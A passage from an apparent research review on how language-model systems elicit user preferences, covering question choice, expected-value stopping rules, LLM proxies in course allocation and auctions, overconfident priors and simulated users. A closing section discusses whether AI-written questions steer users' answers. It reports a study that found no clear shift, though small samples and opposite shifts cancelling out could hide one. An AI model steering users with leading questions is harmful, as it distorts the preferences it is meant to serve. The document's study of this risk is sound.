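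More reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini choose between asking and answering, it asked very few questions if its reasoning effort was set above low. They suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer. The other small models in the study behaved similarly, but the study didn't include the strongest models now available.

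Many systems stop asking when the model's confidence passes a threshold. Dong and colleagues found that the best threshold changed with the task and the penalty for each question. In their guessing game, guessing the right animal earned 1 point and guessing the right disease earned 10. At 90% confidence, becoming certain would raise the expected score by at most 0.1 points for the animal but 1 point for the disease. If each question deducts 0.05 points, at most two more questions could be worth asking about the animal, and at most twenty about the disease. A single threshold would stop at the same confidence in both cases.

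They also tested their EVOI rule on flights. The model saw a user's choices in five earlier rounds and could ask questions before predicting which of three new flights, described by eight features, the user would prefer. Across this and their other tasks, the EVOI rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers supplied the possible questions in advance, so these tests measure how well a system chooses questions and decides when to stop, but not how well it comes up with them.

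### Does it use a decision rule?

| Study | How the system chooses a question | When it stops | How it makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Tamkin and colleagues | GPT-4 writes one it considers informative | After five minutes | GPT-4 predicts from the transcript |
| Handa and colleagues | Highest information gain | After five minutes | Average over possible weights |
| Austin and colleagues | About a feature of a promising or uncertain item | After ten questions | Highest average utility |
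| Choudhury and colleagues, films | Highest information gain | After five questions | The language model suggests films from the answers |
| Dong and colleagues | Highest EVOI after costs | When no question is worth its cost | Highest expected utility |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Highest EVOI after costs | When acting now is worth at least as much as asking | Highest expected utility |

Only the last two systems weigh the benefit of a question against the burden of asking it, and both plan only one question ahead. None of the six uses maximin or minimax regret, so none can give the user a limit on what they might lose.

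A worst-case rule would have an advantage here, because it doesn't use the weights the language model gives to each kind of traveller. For the wedding traveller, a system using minimax regret would book C, which has a maximum regret of $100, whether the reply was twice or four times as likely from someone in a hurry. It would switch only if the model ruled out u1. The $100 limit would still depend on the language model, because it would cover only the kinds of traveller the model had included.

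### Proxies that answer for people

When many people compete for the same items, a system needs far more information from each of them. A language model can act as a person's *proxy* by learning about their preferences and then answering detailed questions on their behalf.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach for assigning university courses. Students normally fill in a form with a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses, and they often make mistakes. In the new method, each student also writes a paragraph of preferences, such as wanting a free day and morning laboratory sessions. An LLM proxy uses the paragraph to compare whole timetables on the student's behalf, and the system trains a model of the student's values on those comparisons.

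In simulations, this raised the value of the students' timetables by 19.3% over the form alone. An earlier method, in which students answered 20 comparison queries themselves, raised it by 14.2%. The proxies gave the right answer more than 71% of the time. Soumalias and colleagues prove that, with a training method designed for noisy answers, the student's true values still fit best as long as the proxy is right more than half the time. This helps with scattered errors, but a proxy that misunderstands one sentence will probably repeat the mistake wherever that sentence matters, and more queries to the proxy won't correct it.

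The simulation reproduced the mistakes that real students make on the form, but not the ones they might make when writing a paragraph. A language model wrote each paragraph from the simulated student's full list of utilities, including which courses went well together, and a real student might forget much of this. Every course also had unlimited places, so the test measured how well the system learned preferences, but not how well it allocated scarce seats.

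Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, gave each bidder in a combinatorial auction a proxy. In the standard method used for comparison, the bidder reports which bundle they want at current prices, what it is worth to them, and what it would be worth without each item in turn. A language model can instead use a general statement. If a bidder at a market stall says they only like red fruit, the proxy can infer that a banana adds no value to any bundle. The best proxy reached nearly efficient allocations with up to five times fewer questions than the standard method, again with simulated bidders.

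The proxies save questions when a bidder's values follow a pattern that a few words can describe, much as a GAI model does when its groups are right. Nisan and Segal's result that some auctions of 30 items need a billion numbers still holds, because a paragraph can't describe a billion unrelated values.

Some of Huang and colleagues' proxies also guard against overbidding by multiplying every inferred value by 0.75. If a proxy infers that a bundle is worth $10, it reports $7.50, which is safe as long as the true value is at least $7.50. A fixed discount is simpler than a worst-case calculation, but it applies equally to well-supported inferences and near-guesses.

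### When the model is too sure of its prior

An overconfident prior from a language model can stop the system from asking a useful question. In the earlier example, asking the traveller "Do you have time to spare on this trip?" was worth $44 because u1 had a probability of 0.6. If the language model instead gives u1 a probability of 0.95, the system calculates that flight A is the best booking after either answer, so the EVOI is zero and it books A without asking. If 60% of such travellers really have u1, flight A is worth $380 to them on average, while asking first and using the correct probabilities would have given $464.

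Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to put far too much probability on a few possibilities and to propose others that contradict earlier answers. Dong and colleagues found GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so for diseases. The models' own biases may also influence the prior. In Kireyev's hotel tests, different models chose very different rooms when given no information about the guest.

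To correct for this, Choudhury and colleagues ask the model for a varied list of possibilities, remove duplicates and any that conflict with the answers, and give the rest equal weight. The last column of the Twenty Questions table shows that checking possibilities against the answers is essential. But equal weights depend on how someone divides up the list, as described earlier. If the model describes four slightly different budget travellers and one hurried one, u1 in effect gets a probability of 0.8, and the system books A.

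Examples of real or realistic users' preferences can improve the prior. In the household tests, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences with no examples and 56% when the prompt included other users' preferences.

### Simulated users and real ones

All the results in this section come from simulated users, except those from the 2023 study and the study by Handa and colleagues. Language models can simulate many users cheaply, but these simulated users answer patiently and usually stick to the preferences in their instructions.

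Researchers have checked the simulated users that stand in for people in several ways. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated user agreed with human annotators on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Choudhury and colleagues used different models to ask and to answer, so that the questioner could not benefit from similarities between the two, and their method kept its advantage. When Austin and colleagues replaced up to half of the answers with random ones, PEBOL still generally did better than the models working alone. None of these checks covers a user who gets bored, misreads a question or discovers a new preference halfway through.

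### Can the questions steer the answers?

A system that writes its own questions can also influence the replies. "Would you hate to waste a whole day travelling?" invites a yes, however much or little the traveller values their time. A participant in Handa and colleagues' study complained that the chatbot that asked open questions ignored much of what they wrote, as though it had its own "agenda".

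Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's questions steered people by comparing the later judgments of those it had questioned with those of people who had only written instructions, and found no shift. But each topic had only 20 to 30 people per method. With 75 people questioned and 25 writing instructions, chance alone would typically move the difference between the groups on an evenly split question by about 12 percentage points. Shifts in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average. Participants said that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of, which could help them form a preference as well as report one.

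In Handa and colleagues' system, the statistical model picks the comparison and the language model only words it, which limits the opportunity for steering. The system also produces a list of weights that a person can read. If it estimates that an hour is worth $70 to the traveller, it can show them that figure so they can correct it before it books.
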